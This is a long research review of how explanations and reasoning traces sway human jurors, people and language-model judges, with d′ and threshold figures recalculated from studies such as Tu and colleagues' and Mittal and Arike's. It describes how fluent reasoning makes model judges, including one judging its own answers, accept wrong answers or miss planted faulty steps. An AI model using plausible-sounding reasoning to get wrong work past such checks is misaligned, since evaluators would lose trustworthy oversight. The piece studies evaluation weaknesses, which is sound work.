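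The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% to 78% with one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly itself, but accepted about 14% of the wrong answers without explanations and about 20% with them. It would have rejected them all if it had compared each answer with its own. Models apparently don't make this comparison unless asked, and on the main set, telling them to answer first recovered only a small part of the rejections lost when explanations were added.

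The drop on the easy set was about half as large as on the main set, so the judges' knowledge did protect them somewhat. But the easy set contains no right answers, so it can't show whether the judges became more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Reasoning traces on factual questions

JUPE's judges could check an answer against an image, but those in Tu and colleagues' study had to rely on their own knowledge. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, the small model that got the "21 Guns" question wrong, answered 500 items from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and got 23.2% right. Ten judges marked each answer, once without its reasoning trace and once with it. They had to mark it "certain" if they were sure it was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection may indicate only doubt.

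Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the proportion of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but their results give it as a share of all 500 answers. For example, they report an overconfidence of 65.8% for Qwen3-8B with the reasoning, which means it accepted 329 of the 384 wrong answers, or 86%. The figures for rejected right answers need the same correction. The table shows four of the judges, first without the reasoning and then with it. All its figures, including d′ and c, are calculated from the published percentages.

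| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

Qwen3-8B reacted like most of JUPE's judges, but more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted in the opposite way. Seeing the reasoning raised Claude's agreement with the answer key from 75.8% to 84.0%, and DeepSeek's from 63.4% to 76.2%. Tu and colleagues take results like these as signs that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence.

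The converted figures suggest the simpler explanation that these judges became stricter, which helps when more than three quarters of the answers are wrong. If right and wrong answers had been equally common, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek's would have risen slightly, from 73% to 76%, because its threshold for accepting answers had been too low and ended up close to the midpoint.

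For all ten judges, weak and strong, d′ is lower with the reasoning than without it. There were only 116 right answers, so none of the four drops in the table is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The ten results also aren't independent tests, because they rest on the same answers. Still, we would expect d′ to rise if the reasoning helped judges find the truth, and it didn't rise for any of them.

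Strong judges sometimes used the reasoning to catch a wrong answer. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B said 1958, but the correct answer is 1957. Its reasoning trace went back and forth and mentioned that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. Strong judges accepted the answer when they saw it alone and rejected it after reading the trace. Similarly, some of Kim and colleagues' participants rejected answers whose explanations revealed the correct one. But a small model may also hesitate before giving a correct answer, and a judge that treats hesitation as a bad sign will reject that answer too. That could be why Claude rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 11 without it.

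The results in mathematics were similar. One test used 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to competition-level problems. Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, accepted 59 of the wrong ones with the reasoning and 37 without it. With the reasoning, Claude accepted fewer wrong answers (38, down from 49) but rejected more right ones (15, up from 2), and its d′ fell by about half. GPT-4o was nearly perfect without the reasoning and made more errors of both kinds with it. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, which rejected fewer right answers with the reasoning (2, down from 14) and also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones.

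### When a better model writes the reasoning

Claude's strictness depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues repeated the factual test with answers and reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.1, which is much more capable than Qwen3-8B and got 46.4% of the questions right. When Claude saw the reasoning as well as the answers, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and rejected 22% of the right ones, up from 8%. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers, up from 17%.

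These figures imply that d′ fell from 2.59 to 0.42 for Claude and from 2.50 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, which is far more than a shift in the threshold. Both judges could tell DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones quite well without its reasoning, but they lost most of that ability when they read it.

Tu and colleagues suppose that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when it led to a wrong answer, but they did not test this, for example by having people rate the reasoning. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is also imperfect because the two models gave different wrong answers. The most important comparison is still sound because each judge saw the same DeepSeek answers with and without the reasoning.

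One likely reason d′ collapsed here but held steady in JUPE is that JUPE's judges could see the image throughout, so they always had evidence that the explanation could not alter. A judge working from memory has no such evidence, and a confident account of a half-remembered fact may replace what the judge would otherwise have recalled. The traces here also showed the full working, whereas JUPE's explanations were short paragraphs. Nobody has yet tested these two differences separately.

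### Sentences that don't belong

Tu and colleagues tested what in a reasoning trace sways a judge by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the beginning or end of some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. One statement was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made some or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

Placing the true statements at the beginning of the trace cut the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted as a judge from 91% to 61%. GPT-4o's share fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. The share barely changed for the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which still accepted 93%. The same statements had less effect on most judges at the end of the trace. Making them false usually lowered acceptance further, but the number of false statements made no consistent difference.

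The inserted true statements are fluent but make the text less coherent, so they test coherence, although the researchers describe them as a test of fluency. The result therefore supports the finding from JUPE's borrowed traces that judges mark an answer down when the text around it is incoherent.

This doesn't show that the judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because Tu and colleagues published only the combined acceptance rate for right and wrong answers in this experiment. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right. DeepSeek accepted only 1% of all answers, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones, and GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of them. A remark about the Earth's orbit isn't evidence of whether an answer is correct. At most it suggests that the model that wrote the trace was malfunctioning.

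### Letting a faulty step through

An evaluator may also ask a model to check the reasoning. If judges could do this well, coherent explanations for wrong answers would be less dangerous, because the judge would find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested this by taking 450 mathematics solutions with human-approved steps throughout and replacing one middle step in each. A language model wrote the new steps, which looked plausible but did not follow from the steps before them.

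In the first test, three judges saw the solution up to a certain step, either faulty or original, and had to say whether that step followed. In the second test, they saw the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one. The d′ values below are again calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Faulty steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | d′ | Flawless solutions said to contain an error |
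|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 2.15 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 2.15 | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | 40.4% |

The judges did fairly well on single steps. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same d′, meaning they were equally good at telling faulty steps from sound ones, but GPT-4.1 let through more than three times as many faulty steps because it had a lower threshold for accepting a step. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did better than both.

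Checking a whole solution was much harder. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. They named the right step only 56% to 68% of the time. Judges asked to find a mistake evidently tend to report one, so the leniency that JUPE measured is not a fixed trait of model judges, and the wording of the task can make them much stricter.

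The judges were more lenient about gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and had the judges rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, which this time could see the original solution and the deleted steps, gave an average of 2.2. No person checked GPT-4.1's ratings, so they are a weak standard, but the judges were also poor at ranking the solutions by completeness. The shortened solutions presumably still read smoothly.

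Mittal and Arike argue that judges pass faulty steps because they sound plausible. Their evidence comes from o4-mini, which missed 36 of the 450 faulty steps. The steps it accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught and more phrases such as "let" and "substitute". In giving its reasons, it used affirming language like "directly follows" for the faulty steps it accepted and mentioned contradiction for the ones it caught. The pattern in the steps is informative because a claim in words is harder to check than an equation. The judge's stated reasons are weaker evidence, since a judge that has accepted a step will naturally say that it follows, whatever led to the verdict.

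These planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. The rest of the solution stayed the same, so the later steps still relied on the original step and clashed with its replacement. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps usually build on it, as they did in the story about the Green Day video, so the reasoning may be coherent but false.

### How far the results reach

None of these studies tested the most capable models available in October 2026, and most of their judges could not reason before giving a verdict. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary models at the lowest reasoning setting, and Tu and colleagues asked only for a verdict. Today's strongest models usually reason at length before answering, which could make them better at checking an explanation.

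The little evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning protects judges is not encouraging. When Cai and colleagues told six open models to reason before choosing a verdict, post-hoc explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 when the models answered directly. But the models that reasoned first gave wrong answers higher ratings even without explanations, and with explanations their ratings rose to about 73, compared with 70 for direct answers. These were small and medium-sized models instructed to reason, so a model trained to reason may behave differently, as o4-mini's results suggest.

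Some newer judges also accept most explanations when asked whether they are correct. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for turning down a request, GPT-6 Luna and two recent open models each rated 2,800 explanations. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for having true reasons. These ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations whose advice would have worked, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

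An explanation can give true reasons and still be poor advice, so some of that mismatch is not the judges' error. But the same prompt also asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on that question. It could work out the consequences of an explanation, yet on the general question of whether the explanation was correct, it answered yes almost by default. Its greater capability had not removed this leniency.

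As models improve, the explanations they write also change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a strong judge can resist short explanations from a small model, but Claude's results show that a judge can be strict with a weak model's reasoning and still accept a strong model's too readily. A judge's resistance seems to depend on how capable it is relative to the model it judges, and both tend to improve together. A developer evaluating a new flagship model often has no stronger judge available, and may use the model itself or another of similar capability.

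The closest thing to a test of that situation is the part of Tu and colleagues' experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers. It accepted 18% of its wrong answers when given only the answers, and 94% when also given the reasoning that had produced them.

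## Why does a coherent explanation persuade, and how much is it worth as evidence?

People believe a claim more readily when they can see how it might be true. Psychologists studied this tendency in jurors long before chatbots explained their answers, and their work suggests several reasons for it. Whether it misleads a judge depends on how often wrong answers come with explanations as good as those for right ones.

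### The story model

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposes the story model of how jurors reach a verdict. Jurors hear the evidence in pieces, from different witnesses, out of order and with gaps. They turn it into a story of what happened, filling the gaps from what they know about similar events and about how people pursue goals. They learn from the trial judge what each possible verdict means and choose the one that best matches their story. The decision therefore rests more on the story than on the evidence.

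In this model, a story is coherent if it is complete, doesn't contradict itself and resembles things that happen in the real world. The last condition goes beyond coherence as used so far. If jurors find only one coherent story, they accept it. If they find several, they should be less certain.

Early studies found that people who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence. In another study, described in OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011), participants gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. They tended to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including some they had never heard. But people might decide first and make up a story afterwards to justify the decision. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran an experiment, published in 1988, in which they made one side's story easier to build and counted the verdicts.

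In one experiment, 130 students heard a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. All the students heard the same 100 sentences, but the order within each side's evidence varied. It was either story order, which followed the events as they happened, or witness order, which followed the sequence in which witnesses gave the evidence at the original trial. The table shows how many students chose "guilty".

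| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students were more than twice as likely to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order as when only the defence's was. The 47-point gap between the two conviction rates is too large to put down to chance, even though each group had only about 32 students and each percentage could be off by around 15 points.

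The experiment shows that something other than the content of the evidence changed many verdicts, but it can't show which verdicts were wrong, because it used a single case without a reference answer. Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than the others, whereas the model predicts that two good stories would make them less certain.

Pennington and Hastie's jurors had to construct a story from the evidence, but an AI's explanation gives the judge a finished story in a sensible order, usually with no rival story beside it. *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, a later paper Hastie and Pennington wrote for trial judges, adds that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. Someone judging an AI's explanation most needs to examine these same things. Trial judges seemed to spend more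 time on them than jurors did, but the researchers had observed only four judges, and most of their research concerned ordinary criminal cases.

Jurors also revise their view of the evidence to suit the verdict. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students rate a set of arguments in isolation, then again after deciding a legal case in which those arguments conflicted. The second ratings had shifted towards the students' verdicts. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) calls this coherence-based reasoning and describes how the facts shape the conclusion while the emerging conclusion changes how people see the facts, until the chosen side looks stronger than it did at the start. A judge who is leaning towards an AI's answer may therefore overrate its weak steps, which would make asking that judge to rate each step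 a poor check on the verdict.

### Explaining a claim raises belief in it

People become more confident that something is true just by explaining how it could be. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the first demonstration, from 1977. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote down why a patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they thought it more likely after explaining it.

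*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews many such experiments and argues that people explain a claim by temporarily treating it as true. They ask how well it would account for the evidence and neglect the alternatives while doing so. Another theory is that when people judge the claim, they more easily recall the arguments they have just thought of. Both theories predict that people will overrate whatever they have just explained.

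The participants in those experiments wrote their own explanations. Someone judging an AI's answer usually reads one instead, which has a similar effect. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, asked 130 people how confident they were in five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half of them also read an explanation. For the Black Death, it said that people avoided the infected, stayed at home and, if they had the money, fled to the country. This describes how quarantine might have worked but offers almost no evidence that it ended the plague. Still, average confidence across the claims was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them.

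In a second experiment, 52 people read the same claims in a conversation between two characters. When the speaker explained a claim, readers were more confident in it (61.7%, compared with 51.0%) and rated the speaker as more reliable (58.4%, compared with 45.0%). Once the analysis controlled for the reliability ratings, the explanation had no detectable separate effect on confidence. The two ratings were closely related, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other. But in a later experiment, explanations made more difference when the speaker seemed unreliable, which fits the idea that people partly treat an explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

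A coherent explanation is reasonable evidence that a person knows the subject, because people who don't know a subject often struggle to explain anything in it. It is much weaker evidence when the explanation comes from a language model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT wrote justifications for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, and readers rated the two kinds almost identically.

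### Detail, jargon and length

Adding detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from the conjunction rule, which states that two things can't both be true more often than either one is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often break this rule when the extra detail makes the whole scenario better fit what they expect. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged how likely a break in diplomatic relations was, and another group judged how likely an invasion together with such a break was. The second group judged its scenario more likely, although it could happen only if the first group's did too. No one saw both versions, so the first group can't have taken "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion.

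If an explanation makes five claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The reasoning about the Green Day video grew one detail at a time, and each detail made the account feel more complete but also gave it another chance to be false.

The rule, however, applies to the whole account. An answer can be right even if a detail in its explanation is wrong, so extra detail doesn't make the answer less probable. A detail that the judge can check may even be good evidence, but it's a mistake to count details as support merely because they fit.

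Another common suggestion is that people mistake ease of reading for truth, because text that reads smoothly feels familiar. If so, a fluent model would have an advantage whatever it wrote. But *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) found, in experiments with 6,698 participants, that people can also be impressed by text that is hard to read.

In one study, 737 people rated circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. For example, one said that some sweets give off sparks when crushed because crushing them can produce visible light. Adding jargon about charged leptons and electromagnetic waves raised satisfaction ratings by 0.68 points but did not make the explanations easier to understand. When jargon replaced the plain words, satisfaction still rose by 0.40 points, although readers found the text harder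 to follow. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis" raised satisfaction.

Readers noticed the gaps in circular explanations written in plain language, but when the explanations contained jargon, they assumed it filled those gaps. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying. These experiments measured satisfaction, not belief, so they don't show that jargon makes people accept false claims. But they do cast doubt on the idea that explanations appeal to people mainly because they are easy to read.

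The length of an explanation has a clearer effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. In the second part of the study, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. They were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

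The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so participants were close to guessing either way. In the simple bell-curve model, these averages correspond to d′ values of roughly 0.14 and 0.25.

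This is partly because each response opened with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", which the researchers varied regardless of how confident the model was. But participants did little better with ordinary explanations in the first part of the study, scoring about 0.6. The models' own confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

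The participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the opening phrase happened to match the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so we don't yet know how people would react to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

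### Which of these mechanisms apply to models?

Model judges behave like the jurors in at least one way, though the cause could be different. Using borrowed traces, Cai and colleagues found that the judges accept an answer more readily when the accompanying text fits it, and become stricter when the text comes from a different question. None of the studies of model judges described above shuffled the sentences of an explanation without changing any of them, which would be closer to Pennington and Hastie's experiment.

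Koehler's theory might also apply to AI models. In Cai and colleagues' study, six open models gave wrong answers higher ratings when told to reason first, even with no explanation to read. This could be because the models mostly looked for ways the answer could be true, or because they reasoned badly. The ratings don't show which.

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient towards the stronger of two models. This fits the idea that an explanation persuades by making its author seem reliable, though Claude may have been responding to differences between the two models' mistakes.

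There is less evidence about the effects of length and ease of reading. Cai and colleagues' test with generic text showed that extra text alone isn't enough to get an answer accepted, but they didn't compare longer and shorter versions of the same explanation. It is also unclear what ease of reading would mean for a model, though the closest equivalent may be how predictable the text is to it.

Language models learn from human writing, where good explanations probably accompany true claims more often than false ones. Models could have learned this association without having anything like a person's sense of understanding. This is a guess, and the only evidence so far is that explanations change model judges' verdicts in some of the same ways they change people's.

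### Putting a number on an explanation

A judge who gives some weight to a good explanation is not necessarily making a mistake. The right amount of weight depends on a comparison between two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(explanation this good | answer right) / P(explanation this good | answer wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, says to multiply the odds that the answer is right by this ratio:

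new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model writes a convincing case for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A right answer is then about 1.06 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing case (0.95 / 0.90). A judge who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A convincing case multiplies those odds by 1.06, giving about 1.58, or a probability of 61%. Even an excellent explanation should hardly move the judge, because a wrong answer would probably have come with an equally good one.

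People seem to give explanations much more weight than that. In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, confidence was 11 points higher with an explanation, which raised the odds from about 1.43 to 2.34. Readers were therefore treating the explanation as evidence with a ratio of roughly 1.6, though this estimate is rough because it comes from group averages. If a model convincingly explained 95% of its right answers, a ratio of 1.6 would be correct only if it did so for at most about 58% of its wrong ones. That may be a reasonable assumption about a human speaker, but a judge shouldn't make it about a language model.

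An unconvincing explanation can be stronger evidence than a convincing one. In the same example, the model fails to write a convincing case for 5% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 0.5. After such a failure, the judge's belief that the answer is right should fall from 60% to 43%. But at these rates, 93% of all answers come with a convincing explanation, so the judge usually learns almost nothing.

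The mere presence of an explanation is even weaker evidence. If a model explains every answer, the ratio for having an explanation is exactly 1, so only the quality or content of the explanation can provide evidence. As models get better at writing, both probabilities in the formula may approach 100%, which would move the ratio for a convincing explanation towards 1 too.

The ratio grows when wrong answers are hard to defend. The table keeps the 95% figure for right answers and the starting belief of 60%, and changes only how often a wrong answer comes with an explanation that satisfies the judge.

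| Wrong answers with an explanation this good | Likelihood ratio | Belief rises from 60% to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 61% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 74% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
| 1% | 95 | 99% |

A checkable proof belongs near the bottom of the table. If the axioms are consistent, a false mathematical statement has no valid proof, so a judge can accept a wrong answer only if the judge misses a faulty step or the proof answers a slightly different question. A historical anecdote or a reading of someone's motives belongs nearer the top, because a model can usually find a plausible story for either side.

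The ratio also depends on the judge, since "this good" means good enough to satisfy that particular person or model. A proof gives a reader who only skims it little more evidence than a well-written anecdote would. An expert who catches the mistake in half of bad explanations gets more evidence than the skimmer from the same text, if the expert finds no mistake in it.

When model judges checked mathematics solutions in Mittal and Arike's experiment, they found no error in 45% to 60% of the flawless ones and in only 6% to 12% of those with a planted faulty step. For judges like these, finding no error has a likelihood ratio of roughly 4 to 10, which would raise 60% confidence that a solution is sound to between 86% and 94%. The ratio would probably be lower for a model's own mistakes, which are likely to be harder to catch than planted ones.

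## When do explanations help a judge tell right from wrong?

An explanation helps when it gives the judge a way to check the answer that takes much less work than finding the answer. Many explanations don't, which is why so many experiments find that judges accept more answers but get little or no better at telling right from wrong. Some strong model judges instead became stricter after reading reasoning traces, but a judge can reject more answers without getting better at telling which ones are wrong.

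People can answer questions more accurately with an AI's analysis than without one. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Afterwards, they believed more strongly in an answer in 35.9% of cases and less strongly in 5.1%. But this compares having an analysis with not having one, so the gain may come more from the AI's conclusions than from its reasons.

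### Checking instead of solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. To check that answer alone, a person has to solve the maze, which may mean exploring every dead end. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, and the time this takes grows only with the length of the route.

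Cheap checking can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether the label is right. A person working with it accepts the right labels and handles the other images alone. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h

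Someone who scores 80% alone would reach 82% with this AI, and someone who scores 50% would reach 55%. The formula assumes the person is as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest, and it leaves out the time spent checking.

Whether an explanation lets readers check an answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld give two examples in which an AI highlights part of a text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlights can mislead. Their invented review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise. The highlight may accurately show what led to the label, but readers need the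 rest of the review to see the mistake. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore care little whether an explanation reports how the model reached its answer, since a proof written afterwards can still show that the answer is right.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they thought the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing the results may have influenced their classifications.

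For some questions, a judge can't use an explanation to verify the answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation of a prediction can settle it. In the task Marusich and colleagues used, a table of facts about a student likewise doesn't determine whether the student passed.

An explanation may also help a judge confirm a right answer without helping the judge rule out a wrong one. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have another route. Similarly, a judge who finds a bad step in an explanation still has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have treated bad steps as evidence of wrong answers when it rejected so many of Qwen3-8B's right answers.

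Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A single valid route proves little here, because the answer depends on how long the other routes are. They predict that drawing one route would not help, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Nobody seems to have tested this, but many real questions have the same form. For example, a diagnosis can fit every symptom and still be wrong if another fits them better.

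### The maze experiments

People may also accept an answer unchecked because checking isn't worth the trouble. Fok and Weld note that someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as this kind of choice, in which people weigh the effort and expected gain of following the AI, doing the task alone or using the explanation to check the answer.

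On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because they saved no effort. In a reading-comprehension task, reading the AI's reasons takes about as much work as reading the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people in total. In the first, 340 people had to choose the right exit with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was wrong about one time in five. Half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw a highlighted route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares.

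The highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated reduction was 0.16 in the small mazes, 0.92 in the medium ones and 1.74 in the large ones. Only the last estimate had a 95% interval that excluded zero (0.89 to 2.76). In the large mazes, people who saw the route also chose the right exit more often.

The later experiments varied the explanation and the payment for a right answer. When the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right") next to a medium-sized maze, people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. Across two experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. It also fell when a right answer earned more money, which fits what Marcoccia and colleagues found.

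These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but a maze is close to an ideal case for checking an explanation. Every wrong suggestion came with a route that passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route to the end would see the error. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer often has no such visible flaw.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models on two kinds of task. They gave 80 students ten questions on logical reasoning about a short text, taken from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Another 100 students had to work out which picture completes a pattern in each of ten visual puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each set, and students earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

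On the LSAT questions, explanations helped a lot. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying it every time. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of students who still found the right answer rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. These figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 89%. The AI's explanations also helped more than explanations written by experts or the probabilities the AI gave each option. The probabilities were a poor guide because the AI was often almost certain of its wrong answers.

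This is the best evidence so far that a language model's explanations can help people both accept right answers and overcome wrong ones. But the figures for recovery from errors come from only four questions and about 20 students per group. The paper also prints the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both accuracy and recovery, so at least one of them may be a copying mistake. An earlier study of logical reasoning in Fok and Weld's table was less encouraging, since people could outperform the AI without seeing any explanation.

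The results differed on the visual puzzles, where seeing the AI's answer helped but nothing the researchers added to it significantly improved accuracy. Students recovered from the AI's errors least often with explanations and most often with probabilities, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055).

In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The explanation was either text or a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. It raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues looked at the 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

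The first version of the paper, from April 2026, claimed a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations persuade people without making them more accurate. The August 2026 revision drops that general claim and concludes that no single form of support is best. The LSAT results and the uncertainty about the puzzles justify the change.

The contrast between the two tasks may arise because explanations of LSAT questions are easier to check than explanations of visual patterns. A reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the text it discusses, sentence by sentence. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, a reader first has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something like this, but warn that the two experiments also differed in the AI model and in the quality of the explanations.

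### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose participants with enough background to understand an explanation, and problems that most of them could not solve. The participants were high school graduates recruited through Prolific, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

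DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning trace, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight of them, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a basic payment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups saw the answer with either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation supporting the answer, or a two-sided explanation, which gives the case for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries and both kinds of explanation.

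The table gives the published acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

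In Palod and colleagues' study, d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher with every kind of explanation than with the bare answer, and highest with reasoning traces. People accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace as without one, and slightly less often with a summary. Only one-sided post-hoc explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

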